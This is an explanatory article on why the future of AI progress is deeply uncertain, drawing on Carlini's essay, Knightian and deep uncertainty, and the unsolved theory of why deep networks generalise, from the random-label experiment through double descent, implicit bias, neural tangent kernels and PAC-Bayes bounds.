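# Deep uncertainty about the future of AI progress

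## What does it mean to say that nobody knows how far AI will go?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build computer systems that do things for which people need intelligence, such as holding a conversation or writing software. Most recent progress has come from deep learning, a family of methods in which programs learn tasks from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Progress has been fast. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, AI systems could not reliably pass licensing exams in law and medicine or write working software from a simple request. By February 2026 leading systems did both, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The report also states that many aspects of the technology's development remain "deeply uncertain". Some people expect AI to overtake human specialists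 at nearly all mental work within a few years, some expect the gains to level off, and others think nobody can say.

### Carlini's wide error bars

*My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (March 2025), by the machine-learning and security researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes a wide range of possible futures for large language models, the deep-learning systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Carlini would not be surprised if, within three to five years, these models outperformed human experts at most or even all economically useful cognitive tasks. He also would not be surprised if, after five years, the best models were only cheaper, somewhat more capable and present in more products, and had not been a turning point for humanity. He expects something in between and does not call either extreme likely, but he treats both as real possibilities and thinks his readers should too.

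In talks he gave between roughly 2018 and 2021, Carlini described language models as fun toys without practical use. He later wrote that he had been wrong. When he wrote this, he was about to join Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, though he said he had no inside information.

Carlini's main argument is that no known law limits how far language models can improve. Critics often say that the models are getting better but the whole approach has a ceiling, and Carlini presents their case at its most persuasive with an analogy about reaching the moon. Each taller tower gets closer, and a hot-air balloon goes far higher than any tower, but neither will ever arrive, because the trip requires a rocket, which is a different kind of machine. Carlini used to think language models were like the balloon. He changed his mind because physics explains why towers and balloons fail, and critics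 have no comparable explanation for language models. They have instead proposed a series of lines that the models supposedly cannot cross, and Carlini thought the models had already crossed several of them, at least in part.

He still believes that something fundamental will get in the way of exponential growth, though he admits to having "no earthly idea" what it will be. His only reason is that people who scale a technology up by many orders of magnitude usually hit problems they did not foresee. He is not even sure who bears the burden of proof. Someone who promises a machine that can do everything ought to show that it is possible, but once a trend has held across six orders of magnitude, perhaps the doubter ought to explain why it should break over the next three.

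### How developers train a neural network

The argument depends on the unusual way people make these systems. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in numbers that represent a text or an image and passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic. The parameters determine how strongly each unit in one layer affects the units in the next. In a network that handles images, the early layers may come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces. Programmers don't write the edge detector themselves, because it forms during training.

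Language models are usually trained to predict the next word in a text. For example, given the sentence "The kettle boiled, so she made the tea" without its last word, the network might assign a probability of 20% to "tea", 15% to "coffee" and 1% to "bed". The training program then computes the loss, a number that measures how bad the prediction was. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct word, here −ln(0.20), or about 1.61. A probability of 100% for "tea" would give a loss of zero. Next, the program works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and moves each one a tiny step in the direction that lowers the loss. If the network gives "tea" 25% after several of these steps, the loss on this sentence has fallen to about 1.39. Training repeats this process over billions or trillions of examples.

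A network could in principle reduce its loss by memorising its training text, but it would then be useless on new sentences. Good performance on data outside the training set is called generalisation, and almost everything people want from a language model depends on it.

Developers call the first and broadest stage of training pretraining. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs that succeed. According to Carlini, the Chinese company DeepSeek produced its model R1 by giving an earlier model hard problems, then training it to do more of whatever it had done when it answered correctly and less of whatever it had done when it answered incorrectly. All of this requires compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. For about a decade,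 larger training runs drove most of the improvement in models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025, more of the improvement has come from the stages after pretraining and from letting models calculate for longer before they answer.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) points out that researchers can, in principle, write down the network, the data, the loss and the rule for updating the parameters, and can record every number at every moment of training. Few sciences have such access to their subject. But these ingredients interact in so many dimensions at once that knowing each of them is not enough to predict what the finished network will be able to do.

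### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

"Nobody knows" can describe very different kinds of ignorance. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished cases where the odds are known from cases where they are not. A gambler can work out the chance of rolling a six because all the faces of a die are alike. A fire insurer can't deduce the chance that a particular house will burn, but can estimate it by counting fires among many similar buildings. Knight's example of unknown odds is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory. The manufacturer can calculate an estimate, but there are too few cases like his for anyone to tabulate how often such estimates are wrong.

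In Knight's terms, the die and the insured house involve risk, because someone knows how the outcomes are distributed across a group of cases. He used "uncertainty" only for situations like the manufacturer's, which is "in a high degree unique". Economists still call uncertainty that nobody can measure Knightian uncertainty.

Knight attached two qualifications that bear on AI. One is that uniqueness comes in degrees. Nothing is wholly without parallel, and anyone can find similar cases by defining similarity loosely enough. Carlini's essay shows how two reasonable comparisons can lead to opposite forecasts. If AI is like computer chips, where each generation of machines helped engineers design the next, rapid growth could continue for a long time. If it is like the American space programme, rapid growth could soon end. NASA's share of the federal budget grew tenfold in three years and fourfold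 again in the next four, then fell by half and never recovered, and nobody has walked on the moon since 1972.

Knight's other qualification is that the manufacturer still acts. The manufacturer judges how far to trust his own estimate, and Knight thought that a person facing a single case treats such a judgment much like a known probability. So people can still put a number on the future of AI under Knightian uncertainty, but they have no record of similar cases to support it.

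Deep uncertainty is a wider idea, and it comes from policy analysis. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the research institute RAND, wanted a way to plan for decades in which surprises are certain. They defined deep uncertainty as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any one or more of the following:

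- "the appropriate conceptual models that describe the relationships among the key driving forces" of the long-term future;
- the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters in those models;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

Knight's manufacturer lacks a table of frequencies. A planner under deep uncertainty may also lack an agreed account of what causes what, and the definition includes disagreement as well as ignorance. AI seems to meet all three conditions. Experts disagree about whether compute, new ideas or AI's own contribution to research will matter most, and they assign very different probabilities to the results. People also disagree about whether a future in which machines do most of the work would be liberation or ruin.

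Governments have begun to plan for deep uncertainty about AI. In *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the UK Government Office for Science described five futures in which progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030, and declined to estimate how likely each one is. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, similarly sets out four scenarios that range from stalled to accelerating progress. The British office adds that collecting more data cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. This claim is stronger than Lempert and colleagues' definition requires, because people who lack the right model now may find it later. Some things can still be predicted under deep uncertainty. *AI Scenarios 2030* states flatly that AI capabilities will keep increasing, but leaves open how quickly.

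### The argument in five steps

Carlini aimed to give readers an intuition and avoided technical argument. The full reasoning from gaps in knowledge to wide error bars is as follows.

1. No accepted theory explains why deep learning works as well as it does, and in particular why trained networks generalise.
2. So nobody can derive the point at which improvement will stop.
3. New methods could shift that point or bring it closer, and nobody can say when such breakthroughs will come.
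4. A confident long-range prediction about AI needs at least one of these things: a theory of why the methods work, a derived limit, or dates for the breakthroughs.
5. Nobody has any of them, so confidence in a long-range prediction is unwarranted.

The claim that there is no theory (step 1) is an empirical claim about the state of the science in 2026, and good enough research would make it false. Even Simon and colleagues, who argue that a theory is on its way, concede that the field has "no unified scientific framework" for why networks perform so well and that practitioners found most of their methods by trial and error. The claim about breakthroughs (step 3) is also empirical. Carlini gives the example that only six months before he wrote, people were saying that models had stopped improving, and then reinforcement learning produced a new round of gains.

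Step 2 is an inference from the lack of a theory of how networks learn to the lack of a known limit on AI. It depends on the assumption that any limit would have to be derived from such a theory, but a shortage of electricity or training text might also limit AI. Step 4 is a standard of evidence for forecasters, which no experiment could establish. The conclusion follows logically from the first four steps, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them.

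The meaning also depends heavily on the words "confident" and "long-range". Carlini gave a 70% chance that if a sceptic named a set of tasks that are trivial for people but that models would supposedly still fail, models would master them within a year or two. He saw no conflict between this forecast and his wide error bars.

### Who accepts the argument and who rejects it

The journalist Derek Thompson's *Nobody Knows Anything* (2026) reaches a similar position from the economic side. In February 2026 the firm Citrini Research published a fictional account of an AI-driven recession in 2028. Share prices fell the next trading day, and IBM lost 13%, its worst day since 2000. Thompson concluded that the leading laboratories do not really know what they are building and that economists do not know how to model it. The fall in share prices is better evidence that investors were unsure than that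 nobody could have known more. But Thompson also drew on private conversations with developers and economists, who struck him as no wiser. His conclusion does not cover narrow facts, such as the rising use of AI.

In *Our Uncertain Uncertainties*, an essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly goes further and describes a future in which the uncertainty lasts another 10 to 15 years, because each advance raises new questions without settling the old ones. He offers this as a scenario to keep in mind, not as a prediction. *AI timelines and theoretical understanding of deep learning*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, links the lack of a theory of deep learning to doubts about expert forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work.

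Two groups reject the conclusion, and they tend to attack different steps. People who trust the trends think a long, regular record of improvement is enough to make a forecast, and deny that a forecaster also needs a theory, a derived limit or a timetable of discoveries (step 4). The inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast in 2005 that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, tried to make that forecast precise enough to test and judged it unlikely to come true. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects the 2030s to be wildly different from any earlier time, yet writes in the same passage that nobody knows how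 far beyond human intelligence AI can go. He is confident about the direction and pace of progress but leaves the end point open. An article from the University of Sydney, which disputes Altman's later claim that the singularity has begun, traces the term "singularity" to the mathematician Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 used it for a moment when self-improving machines set off change too fast for people to predict. Forecasting a singularity in this sense therefore means accepting that what follows can't be forecast.

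People who expect a plateau instead deny that the limits are unknown (step 2). In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reviewed an essay he wrote in 2022 and concluded that he had been right to warn that making models bigger might not cure their basic faults. He wrote the review before reinforcement learning brought its recent gains, and the warning was weaker than a prediction that scaling would fail. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* offers a reason to expect a limit. It describes deep-learning models as large curves fitted to data and says that they struggle to adapt to novelty. If they struggle because they are fitted curves, we can know something about where improvement will stop without a full theory of why networks generalise.

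## Why is it surprising that neural networks work on new data?

The claim that no accepted theory explains deep learning grew out of a puzzle about image classifiers. In the 2010s, researchers trained networks with far more parameters than training examples. According to statistics textbooks, such models would memorise their examples and fail on anything new, yet the networks did well on new images. Between 2016 and 2019, several papers showed that the standard mathematical tools could not explain this.

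### What classical learning theory guaranteed

Suppose a program learns to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs. Its training error is the share of training photographs it gets wrong, and its test error is the share it gets wrong among photographs not used in training. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap, and learning theorists wanted a guarantee that it would be small.

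If someone fixed the program's rule before looking at any data, a few thousand training photographs would give a good estimate of the rule's error in general, just as an opinion poll estimates the views of a whole population. But training chooses the rule after looking at the data, from an enormous number of candidates, and some candidates fit the data by luck. If 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, about one of them will get all ten right, and that person will be no more likely than anyone else to guess the next ten correctly.

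Theorists dealt with luck by looking for a bound on the gap that holds for every candidate rule at once, a property they call uniform convergence. The typical form, as the machine-learning theorist Belkin sets it out in *Fit without fear* (2021), is:

R(f) − R_emp(f) < C × √(cap(H) / n)

- H is the model class, meaning all the rules the method could produce. For a neural network, it contains one rule for each possible setting of the parameters.
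- f is any one rule in H.
- R(f) is the rule's expected error on new data.
- R_emp(f) is its error on the training data.
- n is the number of training examples.
- cap(H) is the capacity, or richness, of the class. One common measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that rules in the class can label in every possible way.
- C stands for constants and slowly growing terms.

Quadrupling the number of examples halves the bound, and quadrupling the capacity doubles it. The inequality holds with high probability if the training data and the new data are independent draws from the same source. But the computer scientist Boaz Barak told Communications of the ACM that real-world datasets do not come from one fixed population in this way.

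A class that is too small may contain no good rule, but the bound no longer keeps the gap small if the class is too large. The practical advice was therefore to enlarge the class only until these two risks balance. The result is a U-shaped curve of test error against model size. A standard textbook concluded that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

For a modern network, the bound can be too loose to be informative. One small image classifier has 1,649,402 parameters and was trained on 50,000 images. If the number of parameters roughly measures capacity and C equals 1, the bound is the square root of about 33, or 5.7. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the gap is below 5.7 for every program, including one that guesses. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 165 million training images, 3,300 times as many. Yet the network classified 86% of new images correctly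 after training on the 50,000.

An empty bound gives no information about whether a network will work on new data. The U-shaped curve did predict failure, but that prediction was in doubt before deep learning took off. Belkin recalls that in 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman asked why neural networks with so many parameters did not overfit, meaning fit the accidents of their training data and so do worse on new data.

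### The random-label experiment

One way to rescue the theory was to find a better measure of capacity. A network with 1.6 million parameters can represent very complicated rules, but perhaps the usual training procedure only ever reaches simple ones, in which case the capacity that matters would be small. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective on the forum LessWrong, describes cautious optimism in early 2016 that researchers would find such a measure. Its author admits that the title exaggerates. The paper it refers to, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues' *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), tested whether trained networks are confined to simple rules.

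The team used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They replaced every training label with a random one, so a photograph of a cat might be labelled "truck". The random labels stayed fixed throughout training, so a network could memorise them but had no pattern to learn. The team trained four networks with the same settings they used for the true labels. Two were smaller versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional networks that scan an image with small filters. The other two were multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

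All four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. Their other results, with optional safeguards against overfitting switched off, were as follows.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
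| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, but they did no better than guessing on the test images, which scores 10%. Memorising took only about 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training. Networks also fitted the training set when the team scrambled the pixels of each image or replaced the images with pure noise. When only some of the labels were random, test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a full-sized Inception network memorised 95.2% of the random labels. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, compared with 59.8% when it was trained on the true labels.

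The two runs of the small Inception show why this undercut explanations based on capacity. Both used the same network, training procedure and number of images, but the generalisation gap was about 0.14 with true labels and about 0.90 with random labels. A bound that depends only on the model class and the number of examples must give the same figure for both runs, and that figure must be at least 0.90 to be correct for the random labels. So it cannot explain why the gap was only 0.14 with the true labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the same point by noting that a network that could reach only simple rules would have failed to fit the random labels.

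Zhang and colleagues concluded from this result that many networks must have a Rademacher complexity close to the maximum of 1. Rademacher complexity is a standard measure of capacity, based on how well a model class can match labels set by coin tosses. They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can match any set of values on n examples of d numbers each. For the CIFAR-10 images as they prepared them, that is about 102,000 parameters, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception.

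Another possible explanation was regularisation, a family of methods that discourage overfitting. Weight decay penalises large parameters, dropout switches off random units during training, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the images. Removing all three reduced test accuracy on ImageNet from 77.8% to 59.8%. But guessing would have scored 0.1%, so most of the network's accuracy did not depend on these methods. They also did not reliably prevent memorisation. With dropout and weight decay switched on, the Inception network still memorised 91% of the random ImageNet labels. The small AlexNet was an exception, because it could not fit random labels when weight decay was on.

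### Why uniform convergence may fail

As Belkin points out, a bound can also depend on the training data, for example by counting only the rules that fit the data well. The experiment left only this kind of bound open, because such a bound can give different figures for true and random labels. After 2016, many theorists derived these bounds from properties of the trained network, such as how far its parameters had moved from their starting values.

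Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how these newer bounds change with more data. They trained five-layer networks on varying numbers of images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Test error fell roughly in proportion to m^−0.43, where m is the number of training images, while the bounds grew at least in proportion to m^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore cut test error by a factor of about 2.7 but raised the bounds on the gap between training and test error by a factor of at least 4.8. Bounds that grow with the training set cannot explain why a larger training set reduces test error. The bounds behaved better when each training step averaged over a larger batch of examples, so the problem depends partly on the training settings.

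Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that in some cases no refinement of uniform convergence would work. Their simplest example is a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a class by the sign of the total. Each input contains a few numbers that reveal its class and a great many that are random noise.

1. Training gives the informative numbers the right weights. The other weights pick up a trace of the noise in the training examples.
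2. The noise in a new input has nothing to do with that trace, so its effect is small and the classifier is almost always right.
3. Now reverse the sign of the noise in every training example. The noise runs directly against the trace and outweighs the informative numbers, so the classifier gets every example wrong.
4. Because the noise is symmetric, this reversed dataset is as likely to turn up in a random draw as the original one.
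5. Uniform convergence requires training error and true error to be close for every classifier on nearly all datasets. It allows a small set of exceptions, but the same set must serve for all classifiers, and each classifier has its own bad dataset. The bound therefore has to be close to 1.

The bound guarantees almost nothing even if H contains only classifiers that training would produce and that make almost no errors on new data. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a two-layer neural network trained to separate points on two nested spheres. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of them, even though its error on new points kept falling as they added training data.

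These tasks are artificial, and the proof covers only two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training and true error in both directions. The result may not hold for networks trained with explicit regularisation. The proof shows that uniform convergence, the field's main tool, can fail on a network that generalises well, but not that it fails on every network in use. The result is also consistent with the older theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains, that theorem leaves open whether uniform convergence can explain why one particular algorithm succeeds on one particular kind of data.

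### Double descent

The U-shaped curve turned out to be only part of a longer one. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) kept the training data fixed and enlarged their models well past the point where textbook graphs stop. Test error typically changed as follows.

1. The smallest models cannot capture the pattern in the data. As they grow, training error and test error both fall.
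2. Test error reaches a minimum, the bottom of the U.
3. Test error then rises as the models begin to fit accidents in the data. It peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can only just fit every training example.
4. Beyond the threshold, training error stays at zero but test error falls again, often to below its earlier minimum.

Belkin and colleagues named this shape double descent. In one experiment, they trained a simplified network, whose first layer stayed at random values, on 10,000 MNIST images. Error on new images peaked at 10,000 adjustable features, where the model was useless as a classifier, and larger models beat the best of the small ones. For an ordinary network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 images in ten classes, the threshold was about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. Random forests, which average the predictions of many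 decision trees, produced a similar curve.

At the threshold there is essentially one way to fit the data, and the fitted curve has to bend sharply to pass through every mislabelled example. A larger model is overparameterised, meaning it has enough parameters to fit the training data in many ways, and training tends to produce one of the smoother fits. This tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well is called an inductive bias. It explains how a perfect fit can be harmless, but theorists still have to explain where the bias comes from in deep networks.

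Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the effect in modern image classifiers and in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They also found it during training, when the test error of a single large network could fall, rise and then fall again. More data could also increase test error, because a model that easily fit a smaller training set might only just fit a larger one. For this reason, some translation models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000. In a blog post, they gave the example of a polynomial of degree 1,000 that passed through all its training points and still followed the true curve closely. They concluded that overfitting does little harm if one goes "all in" with a very large model.

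The dip and peak do not always appear. Nakkiran and colleagues saw them most clearly when they had deliberately mislabelled some of the training data, and the effect often vanished when they stopped training at the best moment. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) says that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and suggests that regularisation may be the reason. Language models may also be too small to reach the peak. By Belkin and colleagues' rule of thumb, the threshold lies near the number of examples multiplied by the number of possible outputs, which for ImageNet is about a billion parameters. A language model that trains on trillions of words and chooses among tens of thousands of possible next words would be far below its threshold. Double descent is therefore good evidence against the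 old rule that larger models eventually get worse, but a poor guide to how language models change as they grow.

### How much of the puzzle is special to deep learning?

The success of neural networks on new data is less surprising than the early papers suggested, because much simpler methods can also fit their training data perfectly and still work on new data. The simplest gives each new example the label of the most similar training example. Its training error is zero by construction, yet researchers have known since 1967 that with enough data its error on new examples is at most twice the lowest achievable.

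Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, ran a broader test on kernel machines, an older family of methods that compare each new example with all the training examples. On six real and two synthetic datasets, kernel machines that fitted the training data perfectly did well on new data, even when many of the training labels were wrong. Some also fitted random labels easily. Wrong labels make it harder to find a useful data-dependent bound on the error on new data, because even the best rule then has some minimum error. The bound would have to fall between that minimum and 1 while the training error is zero. Belkin, Ma and Mandal knew of no bound that did.

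A model can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict new data accurately, which Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) call benign overfitting in *Deep learning*, a survey of the theory. It can occur even in linear regression, a basic statistical method that fits a weighted sum to data. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) gives the conditions for this. The data must vary slightly in many directions that hardly matter for prediction, far more of them than there are training examples, so that the noise can spread among them without harming predictions. These conditions are demanding, and *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) showed that overfitting in linear regression is generally not benign when the true relationship is not linear.

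Double descent is not unique to neural networks either. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) found that linear models can get worse with extra data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows the curves for a linear model and a deep network side by side, and points out that researchers had described the effect decades before it became famous. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) lists earlier work going back to 1989.

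This reply explains why a perfect fit can be harmless better than it explains why deep networks succeed. Zhang and colleagues tried a standard kernel method on the raw pixels of CIFAR-10, and it got 46% of the test images wrong, compared with 14% for the small Inception. Barak told Communications of the ACM that neural networks, unlike kernel machines, learn from the data which features to look for. But when Zhang and colleagues gave the kernel method features from a convolutional network with random filters, its error fell to 17%, so some of the advantage comes from the network's design rather than from learned features.

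The four networks in the random-label experiment differed just as widely from one another. All of them fitted the true labels perfectly, and they had similar numbers of parameters, but their test accuracy ranged from 51% to 86%. The three-layer perceptron had more parameters than the small Inception but made more than three times as many errors on the test data. Researchers can't tell which designs will generalise well from a network's size or training error, so in practice they test them on new data.

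## How much of that success can theory now explain?

Theorists have looked beyond size and training error for an explanation. Some study how training reaches a solution, others study networks of infinite width, and others measure how simple a trained network is. Their work now explains a good deal about small or idealised networks, but much less about large language models.

### Implicit bias

Part of a network's inductive bias comes from the training procedure. Theorists call this implicit bias when nobody has added a penalty to produce it. The simplest example occurs in a linear problem with more unknowns than equations.

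Suppose a model multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. It has one training example, with inputs (1, 2) and a target of 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit perfectly, including (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 2.5). For a new example with inputs (2, 1), those weights give predictions of 10, 7, 4 and 2.5. The training example does not determine which prediction is right. But gradient descent, which trains neural networks through repeated small corrections, always ends at the same solution if it starts from zero.

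1. With both weights at zero, the prediction is 0, which is 5 too low.
2. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is the error times the inputs, or −5 × (1, 2). A step of size 0.1 against the gradient moves the weights to (0.5, 1), and the prediction rises to 2.5.
3. The next two steps lead to (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75). Each step halves the error, and the weights approach (1, 2).

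Every step is a multiple of (1, 2), so the weights can only move along the line through zero and that point. This line meets the line of perfect solutions at a right angle at (1, 2), so (1, 2) is the perfect solution nearest to zero. Its norm, or length, is about 2.24, and every other perfect solution has a larger norm. The same reasoning works for any number of weights and examples. Each gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero remain such a sum. Any other perfect solution equals the one training reaches plus a component at right angles to all the training inputs, which increases the norm without changing predictions on the training data.

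Here theory can predict before training which of infinitely many solutions gradient descent will reach, but it doesn't guarantee that the solution is right. If the true weights were (5, 0), the smallest-norm solution would predict 4 for the new example instead of 10. The solution also depends on the starting point. Gradient descent from (2, −1), for example, ends at (3, 1) instead of the smallest-norm solution.

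Li and Xu (2026) point out in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* that a similar result holds for linear classifiers. With a common loss function, gradient descent converges to the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. They add that most such proofs cover only linear models.

Deep networks are harder to analyse. Simon and colleagues describe how theorists can sometimes solve the equations of training exactly if they remove the nonlinear operations from a deep network. The solutions show that the network learns the strongest patterns in the data before weaker ones. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, which may help to separate real patterns from noise. But nobody has found a general measure of simplicity that deep networks minimise. Simon and colleagues list this as an open question, with candidates including the norm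 of the weights and the length of the shortest program that computes the function.

Theorists understand how training proceeds better than they understand the networks it produces. In the two-weight example, the curvature of the loss is 5, and gradient descent would diverge if the step size exceeded 2/5. In a deep network, the curvature typically rises during training until it reaches 2 divided by the step size, then hovers there because oscillations in the steepest directions push the weights towards flatter regions. When each step uses the whole dataset, equations for this process closely match the training of realistic networks. Simon and colleagues still consider it unexplained why flatter regions sometimes go with better generalisation.

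### Lazy networks and feature learning

A network's width is the number of units in each hidden layer. The mathematics of training gets simpler as the width goes to infinity, just as the gas laws come from treating the number of particles as infinite. This limit depends on how quickly the initial weights shrink as the network gets wider.

Under the usual rule, they shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the width. Each weight in a very wide network then barely moves during training, but so many weights move together that the output changes a great deal. For such small movements, the network is almost exactly linear in its parameters:

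f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

- x is the input and f is the network's output.
- θ stands for the parameters and θ₀ for their starting values.
- ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how fast the output changes as each parameter changes.

This is a larger version of the two-weight problem, with ∇f in place of the inputs (1, 2). Training on squared error turns the network into a kernel machine. Its kernel, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a training step on one example changes the prediction for another. Theorists who know the kernel and the structure of the data can calculate how well the network will do on new examples before training it, and experiments match their calculations. Linearised networks also reproduce double descent.

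Researchers call networks in this regime lazy. These networks do not learn features. Their hidden layers respond to an image almost exactly the same way after training as before, so the theory often overestimates how much data real networks need.

Other theorists found a second limit by shrinking the final layer faster, in proportion to one over the width. At a width of 10,000, the scaling factor is 0.0001 instead of 0.01. The weights then have to move further to compensate, and the hidden layers adapt to the data. Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network of 200 hidden units that learns to imitate a network with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its units moved a long way and clustered around the directions of the smaller network's three units. When they multiplied the output by 30, the units hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

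The feature-learning limit has produced the best-known practical result in this area, a set of scaling rules called the maximal update parametrisation. Developers must choose settings such as the step size before training, and with ordinary scaling the best step size falls as a network gets wider. With the new rules it stays nearly constant, so developers can tune a small model and reuse its settings for a large one. Experiments on transformers confirmed this. But the proof applies to infinitely wide networks and does not fully explain why the rules work so well at practical widths. Exact solutions for networks that learn features exist only in special cases, such as two-layer networks trained on artificial data.

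### Guarantees from simplicity

The PAC-Bayes approach (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") starts from the trained network instead of the training process. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* traces it to David McAllester's work in the late 1990s. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) also gives the intuition behind it, which is that a learner whose preferences suit the data should make fewer errors on new examples. In the simplest version, a theorist assigns a probability to every possible rule before seeing any data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h that makes no training errors then satisfies:

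error on new data ≤ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / n

- P(h) is the probability assigned to the rule in advance.
- n is the number of training examples.
- δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails.

One way to assign the probabilities is to give a rule that takes k bits to write down a probability of 2⁻ᵏ. Rules with short descriptions then get stronger guarantees. With 50,000 training images and δ at 1%, a rule that fits into 10,000 bits has an error of at most about 14%. The small Inception network from the random-label experiment takes about 53 million bits if each parameter is stored as a 32-bit number. That gives a bound of roughly 730, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. A useful bound would require a much shorter description of the trained network.

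The formula also gives different bounds for true and random labels, as a successful explanation must. Writing down 50,000 random labels in ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and almost no such set has a shorter description. A rule that reproduces them therefore gets a bound of about 2.3, which guarantees nothing. True labels follow patterns, so a much shorter rule may fit them.

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that the textbooks do not need rewriting. His central point is that a good learning method can allow complicated rules and still favour simple ones, which he calls a soft inductive bias. PAC-Bayes methods have produced informative bounds for models with billions of parameters, and Wilson regards them as consistent with large language models. He concedes that deep learning is mysterious in other ways.

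Wilson answers the claim that generalisation in very large models contradicts statistical theory, but he does not explain why training finds compressible networks. Li and Xu object that these bounds treat the network largely as a black box and reveal little about how its design affects generalisation. Simon and colleagues find the compression view plausible but want to know how the network and its training produce the compression.

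### Two general theories from 2026

Two papers from May 2026 try to explain generalisation in networks that learn features. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) follows a network's predictions during training. It divides errors on the training set into patterns that change the network's parameters, called the signal channel, and patterns that do not, called the reservoir. Litman and Guo prove that errors in the reservoir, including any caused by noisy labels, cannot affect predictions on new data because they never change the parameters.

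Noise can also get into the signal channel, but ordinary training weakens it. Each training step normally uses a small random batch of examples. A real pattern pushes the parameters in the same direction from batch to batch, so its effect grows in proportion to training time. Random differences between batches partly cancel out, so their effect grows only with the square root of training time. After 100 times as many steps, the pattern's effect is 100 times as large, while the effect of the random differences is only ten times as large. Noise that all the batches share keeps building up, but more slowly when the training set is larger, assuming that replacing two training examples would hardly change the gradient.

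Under Litman and Guo's strongest theorem, the changes in a network's predictions on training data exactly determine the changes in its predictions on new data. This holds even when the network learns features, but it requires a loss such as squared error. Language models usually use logarithmic loss, for which the theory can only bound the gap between predicted and actual changes. In an experiment well outside the lazy regime, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.991, with a relative error of 16.5%.

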